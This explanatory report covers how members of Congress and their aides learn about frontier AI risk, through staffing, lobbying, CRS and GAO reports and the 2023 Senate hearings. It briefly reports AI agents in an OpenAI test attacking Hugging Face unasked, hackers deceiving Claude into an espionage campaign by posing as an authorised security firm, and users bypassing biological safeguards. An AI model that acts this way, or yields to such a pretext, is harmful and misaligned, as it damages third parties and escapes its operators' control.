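# How members of Congress and their staff learn about frontier AI risk

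## Who in Congress has to understand frontier AI risk?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier labs, build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Congress has the power to write national rules for frontier AI. Few of its 100 senators and 435 voting representatives have technical training, and all of them also vote on farm subsidies, fighter jets and hospital payments. Their beliefs about the dangers of AI depend a great deal on their aides and on whoever informs those aides.

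Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass casualties or comparable harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone with no laboratory training follows a model's instructions to grow and spread a dangerous virus. Accidents are unintended. For example, a utility might let an AI system run part of the power grid, and the system might misread a fault and black out several states in winter. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

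The virus and the blackout are hypothetical. Loss of control probably sounded the most like science fiction in 2023, but it now has small real precedents. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that frontier models have "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". In July 2026, for instance, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported the next month that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI moved to contain them, so the attack fell far short of a catastrophe.

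### Congress after the November 2026 elections

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no broad law on frontier AI. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024, reviewed the narrower measures it had passed in a February 2026 talk, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*. According to Wagstaff (2026), they consisted of a ban on sharing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or computer-generated, and scattered research programs and pilot projects, many of them in the annual defense bills.

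The people who would write a broader law are about to change. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Republicans run both chambers until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become House speaker, and Senate Democrats have re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader.

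These majorities fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate under its current rules. They fall further short of the two-thirds that both chambers would need to override a veto by President Trump, who has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. So a frontier AI law in 2027 needs Republican votes, and what Republican aides read matters about as much as what Democratic aides read. In November two Democrats and a Republican launched a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which now has more than two dozen members. But as of December 4, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. Lawmakers also disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

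Many of the members will also be new. NPR's *The record-setting pace of retirements from Congress continues, led by Republicans* (2025), updated through the end of May 2026, counts 72 sitting members who are retiring or running for another office, not including any defeated by voters.

### Inside an office

House members have small staffs. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 6,680 staff in 441 member offices, or about 15 each. Roughly eight of those 15 work in Washington and the rest work in the district. Some of the Washington staff answer the phones, keep the calendar or deal with the press.

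A chief of staff runs the office. Under the chief, a legislative director leads the policy team and briefs the member, and several legislative assistants divide up the subjects. *Congressional Staff* (2025), by Congress's own nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (CRS), draws on a decade of job advertisements. In those advertisements, a legislative assistant covers one to nine issues and needs up to two years of relevant experience on Capitol Hill. The assistant drafts bills and amendments, writes memos and speeches, answers constituent mail and meets with interest groups. House legislative directors cover up to seven issues themselves while supervising the rest of the team. CRS cautions that it cannot tell whether the advertisements are representative, but the person who "does tech" for a member of Congress often does banking and education too. Even Wagstaff, whom Kelly's office took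 on for her knowledge of AI, also covered NASA, commercial space and aviation.

Senators have more staff than House members. Job advertisements for Senate legislative directors describe teams of 12 to 18 people, and assistants there can specialize a little more.

Committee staff work for the committee's chair or its senior minority member. They cover only the committee's subjects, organize its hearings and typically draft most of the text that has a real chance of becoming law. An assistant in a personal office might write a bill that her boss introduces but no committee takes up. If a committee does take it up, its staff will probably rewrite it.

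Petersen found that House committees had 1,170 staff in 2023, down 38 percent from 1977. Most of the drop came between 1994 and 1995, when the number fell from 1,947 to 1,258. Newt Gingrich became speaker in 1995, and his push for smaller government also closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Congress's technical advisory agency. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles a good deal of technology legislation, had 88 staff in 2023 to cover everything from drug prices to pipelines.

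The party that controls a committee also does most of its hiring. In the Senate, the minority is entitled to at least a third of a committee's staff money, and the majority can take most of the rest. Democratic chairs will therefore be recruiting this winter while Republican committee aides look for work, and some of the people who draft AI bills in 2027 may not have started yet.

Short tenures are normal among congressional staff. LegiStorm (2026), a company that sells data about Congress, publishes a turnover index, weighted by salary, on which 0.5 means that half an office left within a year. The average for 2025 was 0.72 in the House and 0.29 in the Senate. That year is a poor one to generalize from, because many Republican aides left to join the new Trump administration. Others went to the private sector, and LegiStorm counted a record 866 members and staffers who moved from Congress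 into lobbying that year.

The number of main entry-level jobs in the House also fell, from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, according to Omar Awan, who runs a data firm that tracks House payrolls. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that interns and other temporary staff now supply about 19 percent of the House's staff capacity, compared with 21 percent for legislative staff.

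This matters for AI because aides seem to learn more when they expect to stay. Fong, Lowande and Rauh (2023), in *Expertise Acquisition in Congress*, matched employment records to invitations, applications and attendance lists for training sessions run by three Washington nonprofits. They found that staffers were more likely to acquire expertise when their jobs were more secure. An aide who expects to leave within a year has little reason to learn how labs test models for biological risk.

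The evidence on how much technical knowledge Congress has now is mostly testimony. When researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center interviewed people in and around Congress, nobody thought it had enough scientific and technical expertise to deal with emerging technology. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior aides called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important and 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. That survey predates the debate about frontier AI. A more recent figure comes from Wagstaff, who says the science fellowship that sent her to the Senate had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so offices want more specialists than they can get.

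### "My boss wants to do something on AI"

Samuel Hammond works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank. He told Transformer, for *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, that Hill aides keep coming to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Suppose one of them is a 26-year-old legislative assistant who has until Friday to come up with options.

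Her safest first call is to CRS, which will send her a primer or have an analyst talk to her by phone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also writes technology assessments, though a new one would take far longer than she has. If she is organized, she will also ask her party's committee staff which bills are advancing.

After that she relies mostly on people outside Congress, many of whom will have written to her already. The frontier labs and big technology companies employ lobbyists who are willing to arrange a briefing, perhaps with a researcher to answer the hard questions. Transformer has reported that company briefings fill the gap where independent expertise is missing. Her boss may have heard from the same companies' chief executives at a hearing or, if a senator, at the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings with outside experts that Schumer convened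 in late 2023. Someone may forward her a long government-commissioned study of AI risk. The office down the hall may have a technology fellow, a specialist usually paid by an outside organization, who may be the only person on the corridor who has ever trained a model.

The staffer will then start getting invitations. Stanford runs a boot camp for congressional staff, and a network that Hammond's think tank co-sponsors takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Advocacy groups will also want to meet with her. They range from trade associations to Irreplaceable, which launched a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development. If her boss is a Republican, she may well end up visiting Hammond's office.

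Within a week, a congressional office can collect more material on frontier AI risk than one person could read in a month, nearly all of it free. Public money funds the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), while companies, foundations and donors pay for almost everything else.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

The political science paper *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a theory of why outsiders give away so much work. It starts from the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. This looks wasteful under either of the usual accounts of lobbying. If lobbyists exchange campaign money for votes, it makes little sense to pay for votes they would get anyway. If they use information to change legislators' beliefs, they should give most of their attention to the undecided,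 who get rather little.

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their group's goals, rather than trying to change anyone's mind. Legislators are short of time, so lobbyists give these allies policy analysis, political intelligence (who is wavering, what the other side plans) and labor, which lets them get more done.

The model uses consumer theory. One axis shows progress on the lobbyist's issue, and the other shows progress on everything else. An office has a fixed amount of effort, so it faces a trade-off between the two, which is the budget line. The member's preferences determine which point on the line the office chooses. Exchange and persuasion change those preferences, while a subsidy moves the budget line without changing them.

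A hypothetical office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it research that saves 20 hours. Hall and Deardorff assume that an office with more resources divides its effort in the same proportions as before, so it now does 12 hours' worth of work on AI and 108 on everything else. Only 2 of the 20 donated hours have gone to AI, and the other 18 have gone to other issues. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant.

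They think a matching grant is closer to real life, because a draft amendment is no use until an aide works on it. If the lobbyist adds an hour for each hour the office spends on AI, the office makes twice as much progress per hour on AI as before, and it may well move five hours over from other subjects. It would then spend 15 hours on AI, which count as 30, and 85 hours on other issues, down from 90. How far an office shifts depends on how willing the member is to trade progress on one issue for progress on another.

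Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially productive ones such as committee leaders, while leaving opponents alone and seldom bothering with the uncommitted. They also expect groups with no campaign money to get meetings, because those groups offer help with legislative work. This bears directly on the nonprofits that lobby on AI safety. Hall and Deardorff leave room for persuasion only when the member's preference is weak, a public vote is likely, and the outcome is in doubt, all at once, which they think is fairly rare.

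AI fits the theory a little awkwardly. The assistant with the Friday deadline has a topic but no objective, which makes her boss uncommitted in Hall and Deardorff's sense. The theory predicts that lobbyists will mostly skip that office, but they plainly don't. Perhaps positions on AI are still unsettled enough for persuasion to work, or perhaps the groups are offering some help now to find future allies. The theory also assumes that legislators can easily tell what a group wants from its past public testimony and reports. That assumption seems less safe with organizations that are only a few years old and whose funders an aide has no time to look up.

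Where the theory does hold, influence is hard to see. Suppose a senator who is already uneasy about AI-assisted bioweapons gets a draft bill and an expert's help, and introduces a bill she would otherwise never have pursued. An experiment that looked for changes in legislators' opinions would miss this influence, because her opinion didn't change. Hall and Deardorff don't fault the senator, but they object that this kind of help goes mainly to causes whose backers can pay for it, so that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised".

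## What do Congress's research agencies say about AI risk?

Like lobbyists, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) gives offices free research, but both parties can use it. By law, CRS works only for Congress, though other people read its public reports. Peru's Congress, for instance, has translated one into Spanish as Theohary and Sayler's *Inteligencia artificial agéntica y ciberataques* (2026).

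The reports range from two-page explainers to long studies. An office can also ask a CRS analyst for a briefing or a confidential memo, neither of which CRS publishes. So the public reports are only part of what CRS tells Congress about AI, and its analysts may well be blunter in private.

CRS sets out options for Congress, usually including taking no action, with the arguments on each side, but it doesn't recommend policy. When CRS wrote this year about the federal government's dispute with Anthropic, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the agency gave lawmakers several options "rather than endorsing a specific response".

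The rule makes sense for an agency that has to keep the trust of both parties, but it is less helpful on a subject where experts disagree. If an aide asks whether AI systems could escape their developers' control, an analyst can accurately report, without offending anyone, that some computer scientists think this is among the gravest dangers of the century and others think it is a distraction. But the aide still won't know which experts have tested recent models, or what evidence would settle the question.

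Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) can judge facts even though they are barred from recommending policy. On AI the two are hard to separate, because anyone who calls a catastrophe plausible sounds like an advocate of regulation. In their public reports, CRS analysts mostly attribute such claims to someone else.

### Seventy-five titles

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the agency's own AI publications. The list, updated on November 20, has 75 titles under 12 themes, counting a video and its podcast version as one.

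| Theme | Titles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of technology and regulation | 13 | Regulating Artificial Intelligence |
| Defense and national security | 12 | Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks |
| Infrastructure | 10 | Data Centers and Water |
| Generative AI | 7 | DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence |
| Economics and labor | 7 | The Macroeconomic Effects of Artificial Intelligence |
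| Biological sciences | 5 | Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues |
| Finance | 5 | Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets |
| Health care | 5 | FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices |
| Facial recognition and biometrics | 4 | Biometric Technologies and Global Security |
| Patents and intellectual property | 3 | Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law |
| Elections | 2 | Artificial Intelligence and Campaign Finance Policy |
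| Right of publicity | 2 | The Right of Publicity and Artificial Intelligence |

None of the 75 titles mentions catastrophic or existential risk, and none contains the word "risk" or "frontier". Eight are about data centers, including one for a list of CRS staff to call about the subject.

Titles are only a rough guide to what the reports cover. CRS favors neutral titles, the list is a selection, and a report on cyberattacks can discuss severe harm that its title doesn't mention. Still, an aide who searched the list for "loss of control" would find nothing and would have to guess which reports to open.

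### The general reports

Laurie Harris, a science and technology policy analyst at CRS, wrote the first version of the agency's report *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023). She listed concerns about made-up answers, disinformation, biased output and lost jobs. She also mentioned "capability overhang", meaning abilities that neither a model's developers nor its users had expected, but treated it as background and did not connect it to any danger. One of her questions for Congress was whether to require independent testing of the biggest models.

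Two years later Harris wrote a much longer report, CRS's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She wrote that AI is "neither inherently good nor inherently bad", and her examples of risk were job losses, biased decisions and surveillance. Supporters of regulation think it would make AI systems safer and more predictable. Opponents say that existing laws can handle the risks and that new ones could help China take the lead in AI. She also described a California bill on severe harms, such as AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

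Harris used the word "existential" only in a quotation, from a 2024 Stanford report arguing that governments can't wait for complete information before they act. But she said in her own words that making AI systems follow human goals and values remains a technical challenge, and that researchers are still looking for reliable ways to do it. This is about as close as the public reports come to a judgment on loss of control. For that statement, CRS cites a World Economic Forum article and no technical research.

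Harris sorted Congress's options into four groups: relying on the powers that agencies already have, writing new rules, supporting American AI development, and working with other countries. She gave both benefits and drawbacks. For example, leaving the law alone would spare developers new burdens, but states would keep passing their own AI laws and companies would have to comply with all of them.

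### Executive Order 14409

Chris Jaikaran and colleagues explained Executive Order 14409 to Congress in CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), five weeks after President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026.

The National Security Agency leads the development of classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, which determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". A company may give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Companies can decline to take part, and they don't need a license.

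President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, instead required companies to report on models based largely on the computing used to train them. As Harris explained, the threshold was at first 10^26 operations. Reportedly, no model in use at the time had needed that much, but by May 2025 xAI's Grok-3 had passed it. A computing threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of what a model can do. A test of hacking ability measures danger more directly, but only the danger from hacking.

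Jaikaran and colleagues identified several weaknesses in the new scheme. Major developers might stay out, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details about models would also give hackers a new target. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

CRS also described a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks and other external threats. Later that month, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. Under that distinction, the break-in looks like a safety failure, and CRS's account of the order doesn't indicate that the government's tests would measure whether a model attacks someone unasked.

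Jaikaran and colleagues asked whether Congress should keep relying on voluntary testing or require testing before release. They pointed to bills on testing and transparency, including a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft is nearly 270 pages long, according to Transformer, so an aide might reasonably read only the two-page version.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

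CRS's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), by Catherine Theohary and Kelley Sayler, covers AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with limited supervision. Its main example is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers tricked Claude, Anthropic's model, by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running authorized tests. By Anthropic's account, they automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, which targeted about 30 organizations, and stepped in only for decisions such as choosing targets.

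In the February 2026 version of their Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, Theohary and Sayler described a cyberattack reported by Anthropic as the first documented case orchestrated by AI. They added that some researchers doubt it was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, but they didn't give the researchers' reasons. An aide who reads the report therefore learns that the case is disputed but can't judge who is right. CRS updated the report in July, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress.

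Theohary and Sayler also told Congress about the AI Futures Steering Committee, which the 2026 defense bill created at the Pentagon. The committee must plan for systems more advanced than any that now exist and study the path toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a theoretical AI capable of human-level cognition. It owes the congressional defense committees a report by January 31, 2027, four weeks into the new Congress. Theohary and Sayler also asked whether companies should have to submit models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that now tests models by agreement with the companies.

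Todd Kuiken, who covers biology for CRS, updated its *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) on November 16. He wrote that some researchers argue people could misuse AI to make dangerous biological or chemical compounds, and that a federal standards agency has warned that AI could design harmful DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss. But he cautioned that a sequence designed by AI is only a prediction until someone makes it in a laboratory and tests it, and it may not work.

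Kuiken used the phrases "loss of control" and "catastrophic risks" only when describing what the labs had published. In May OpenAI released a framework that listed loss of control among the risks the company assesses. In June Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency.

The federal safeguards Kuiken described apply mostly to laboratory work. Under a White House policy of November 5, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check their customers and the sequences they order. The duties fall on suppliers and buyers, not necessarily on AI developers. The purchasing rule would not bind an attacker without federal funding. Scientists, biotechnology firms and AI companies had asked Congress earlier in the year to make screening mandatory,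 and he listed that among the options. Congress could also put the White House policies into law, or leave the matter to the executive branch and monitor the results.

In an earlier report, Kuiken (2023) also warned that restricting who can use a model, what data it learns from or what it is allowed to do could affect the tools biologists use for design.

Most of the recent evidence in these two reports came from the labs. Anthropic reported the spying campaign, and in September 2026 it reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards. It described these users as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. CRS does not test models itself, so an aide who turns to it for a neutral account of what frontier AI can do is relying partly on what the companies chose to disclose.

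### The Anthropic dispute and antitrust law

The dispute between Anthropic and the federal government began with a contract, when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company shut both off for everyone until the department relented on June 30.

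CRS's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (Harris et al., 2026) deals mainly with innovation and competition, including Anthropic's revenue, trade groups' worries and Claude's rise to the top of Apple's list of free apps. It covers severe risk only briefly. It mentions that Anthropic at first limited one model to about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models independently, which found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it examined.

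One of their five questions for Congress was how government action against a company over its safety measures might affect the industry's work on safety and security. The others concerned revenue, future contracts, the cost of switching models and American competitiveness. Congress could hold oversight hearings, legislate, or wait for a settlement or further court action. A California judge struck down one of the Pentagon's designations in August, and a federal appeals court upheld another in September.

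CRS analysts have to choose which questions to address, even when they don't recommend an option. A report that started from autonomous weapons, or from the reliability of frontier models, could have been just as neutral and left readers with quite different worries.

The rule causes less trouble on legal questions, because a lawyer can explain what the law allows without first deciding how dangerous the models are. Jay Sykes of CRS, for example, has written a short piece titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety Collaboration and Antitrust Law*. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has explained that regulators rightly distrust agreements between competitors, but that fear of an investigation can stop cautious companies from working together on safety. It suggested a legal safe harbor, perhaps modeled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Senators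 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models.

### The Government Accountability Office

GAO compares what federal agencies have done with what the law requires and recommends fixes. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully carried out federal requirements on AI. Harris found that 31 of these were still open in May 2025.

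This kind of auditing works when there is a law to audit against. Congress has passed laws on how the government uses AI, including one that requires agencies to list their AI systems, so GAO can check whether they did. But Congress has passed no broad law on frontier models, and Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary participation, so even a skilled auditor has few requirements to check a frontier lab against.

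GAO also has a science team, which it set up in 2019 to take on the old work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, according to Transformer. It writes technology assessments and short explainers, including some on generative AI and AI agents. Its assessments usually end with policy options instead of recommendations, so, like CRS analysts, the team generally doesn't tell Congress what to do on contested questions.

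GAO could do more if Congress asked. In 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to report what powers they had over AI and whether they needed others. Harris noted that few seem to have published a full answer, and suggested that Congress could direct GAO to find out what powers they have. Congress would then at least know which agencies, if any, could act on a dangerous model today.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

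Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the requests. The staff answered some questions quickly, but in-depth studies took longer and could each cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The requesting committee got the full report, and every member of Congress could get a summary.

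The OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or roughly 33 a year. When it closed, it cost $22 million a year, or $45 million in today's money according to Transformer. Closing it saved a tiny part of the federal budget, but Congress's own agencies were an easy target for Gingrich. One opinion piece at the time called the closure "Death by Congressional Ignorance".

Some supporters of a new version are on the right. Kevin Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, and Zach Graves, now at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued for one in a 2018 paper for the R Street Institute, another right-of-center think tank. Kosar thinks Congress needs a broker who can help legislators "understand what they're not being told". He calls GAO's science team "better than nothing" but doesn't consider it a full replacement.

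Supporters can also point to Germany, which never closed its equivalent office and had a parliamentary study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release. On catastrophic risk, an office like the OTA might be able to bring together experts who disagree, make them answer one another, and say where the evidence is stronger, which is hard for a single CRS analyst. A board with members from both parties would have approved the study in advance, which should give it some protection from the losing side. That protection is limited, since the old OTA had such a board when Congress shut it down.

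One objection to an equivalent office is its cost, which Graves thinks would now be closer to $100 million a year than $45 million. Kosar calls spending on the legislative branch a rounding error in the federal budget, but voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff. Graves points out that committees matter less than they did in the 1990s, so an office that worked mainly for committee chairs would miss many of the people who now shape bills. Expanding GAO's team or hiring more committee staff might be cheaper and could happen sooner.

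Hiring would be difficult too. Frontier labs pay far more than Congress can, and Kosar concedes that a new office wouldn't attract people at the cutting edge of AI. He thinks it could still find people who know much more than the average legislator. Such staff could probably explain how a model works or spot a weak argument in a company briefing, but they couldn't establish whether an unreleased model is dangerous without seeing the model or the results of someone else's tests. Jaikaran and colleagues noted that the government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the results. A revived OTA would need some right of access to those results, or it would end up citing the same company reports as CRS.

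Congress could create such an office at any time and fund it at any level, but Kosar says members don't seem to want to.

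## What did AI executives tell Congress in 2023?

In 2023 Congress had no office that could test a frontier model, so it turned to the people who built them. By early June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). Altman asked for meetings, whereas Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had testified a few years earlier only after threats of subpoenas. He did much of this work himself because OpenAI's public policy chief led a team of only five experts.

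### Dinner with 60 House members

On May 15, the evening before he testified in the Senate, Altman had dinner at the Capitol with about 60 House members. The hosts were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became speaker that October. Only members could attend (NBC News, *House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Anna Eshoo, who co-chaired the congressional AI caucus, had originally invited Altman to speak to the caucus, but the leaders of both parties insisted on opening the evening to the whole House. Kevin McCarthy, then the speaker, had already taken members to MIT for a crash course on AI. "We'll continue this to make sure we educate everybody on it," he said (Goba 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*).

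Altman put ChatGPT on a big screen and asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. Johnson said afterwards that this "kind of also freaked us out". The demonstration was a good way to show legislators that a machine could do some of their office's work, although a post office bill is about the easiest kind of legislation to write. They learned very little from it about catastrophic risk.

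CNBC (2023) spoke to about half a dozen members outside, and they had taken rather different things from the same two hours:

- Ro Khanna, whose California district covers part of Silicon Valley, heard that AI is "a tool, not a creature" and does tasks rather than whole jobs. He thought the evening helped "refute some of the hype".
- Darrell Issa, a California Republican, heard that AI couldn't go forward without some legislation, but that shutting down its momentum would be harmful.
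- Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, had discussed with Altman whether governments could regulate the precursors of AI, much as they do the raw materials for nuclear weapons. He suggested an international registry of who has enough computing power to build advanced systems.

None of the members CNBC quoted mentioned biological weapons or loss of control, although before the dinner Johnson had spoken to NBC News of an "unprecedented threat" to humanity. Khanna's summary used Altman's own words. The next morning, Altman told senators under oath that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and was good at "tasks, not jobs".

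### The Senate hearing on May 16

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators as attending the hearing. Altman testified with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has long criticized the AI industry's claims.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, read Altman's own earlier remark back to him, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked him for his biggest nightmare. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, shows that Altman replied with several paragraphs about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and said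 he doubted it was employment. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but he didn't explain how.

He was more specific about nearer dangers. He said one of his greatest concerns was AI's ability to manipulate voters, including through one-on-one conversation, with an election due the next year. He also expected GPT-4 to automate some jobs completely, but thought better ones would replace them.

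The catastrophic examples came out when senators pressed him for rules. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to say what they would do about it. Altman proposed three things:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the license away.
2. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet.
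3. Independent experts would audit the results.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said that a limit based on computing power would be easiest, but that one based on capabilities would be more accurate. His examples of such capabilities were changing people's beliefs or behavior and helping to create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he intended licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models of 2023.

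The written statement leaves out most of this. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) has headings for privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy, but none for biological weapons or loss of control. Altman did mention that an outside group had tested whether GPT-4 could act autonomously, and he promised tests for abilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration", a softer request than the one he made aloud, because a company can register a model without needing permission to build it.

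Kennedy asked in a written follow-up for a specific list of the tests a model has to pass. In his June 22 answers, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), Altman wrote that OpenAI was constantly refining its process. Sometimes it set a numerical target, such as how often a model must refuse a certain kind of request. At other times it released a model once its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a point it believed was safe enough. There was no standard list, so a licensing agency would have had to write one, probably with a lot of help from the labs. Altman also conceded that nobody had worked out how to define the models that would need a license, or how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

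The other two witnesses disagreed with him and with each other. Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company could offer a system to, say, 100 million people, plus an agency with the power to recall products. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked her whether AI needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so", and Graham replied that he couldn't understand how she could believe that.

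Graham compared frontier AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said he had concluded that Congress "absolutely" had to have an agency. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend others.

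Other senators were less sure. Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme that would cover something so broad. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and that he would rather let injured people sue. Blumenthal warned that the companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that had no scientists of its own.

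Many of the senators' questions were about subjects they already worked on. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about Garth Brooks songs. Amy Klobuchar, who led a committee that handles elections, asked about false polling places and the survival of local newspapers. Toward the end, Altman said it was appropriate that the hearing had mostly covered current risks, but asked senators to spend time on more capable systems as well. Marcus also observed that long-term risks had received less attention. The hearing changed the tone in Washington, but the senators who attended learned much more about deepfakes than about how people might lose control of an AI system.

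### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the same subcommittee a much more definite warning on July 25. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he listed bias among the short-term risks and threats to humanity among the long-term ones. He considered the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, a medium-term risk, to have the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

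Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that most people can't make biological weapons today because some steps require specialist knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. In testimony reported by Fox News, he said Anthropic had studied the problem with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing AI tools could already supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from those tools, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. He warned that many more people could then carry out large-scale attacks.

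Amodei was therefore making a claim about probability, and his deadline fell between July 2025 and July 2026. Newspapers shortened this timeline. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that the danger might come "in as little as two years". TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) mentioned human extinction in its headline and reported that senators of both parties were alarmed.

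The evidence was weaker than the wording suggested. It consisted of one company's study of the kind of product it makes, and an extrapolation from the result. The senators could not repeat the study. The forecast also depended on the assumption that attackers mainly lack information, but someone who has never grown cells in a lab may kill them even when following perfect instructions.

Amodei asked for new models to pass rigorous safety tests before public release. He also wanted more secure AI supply chains and government money for testing, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023).

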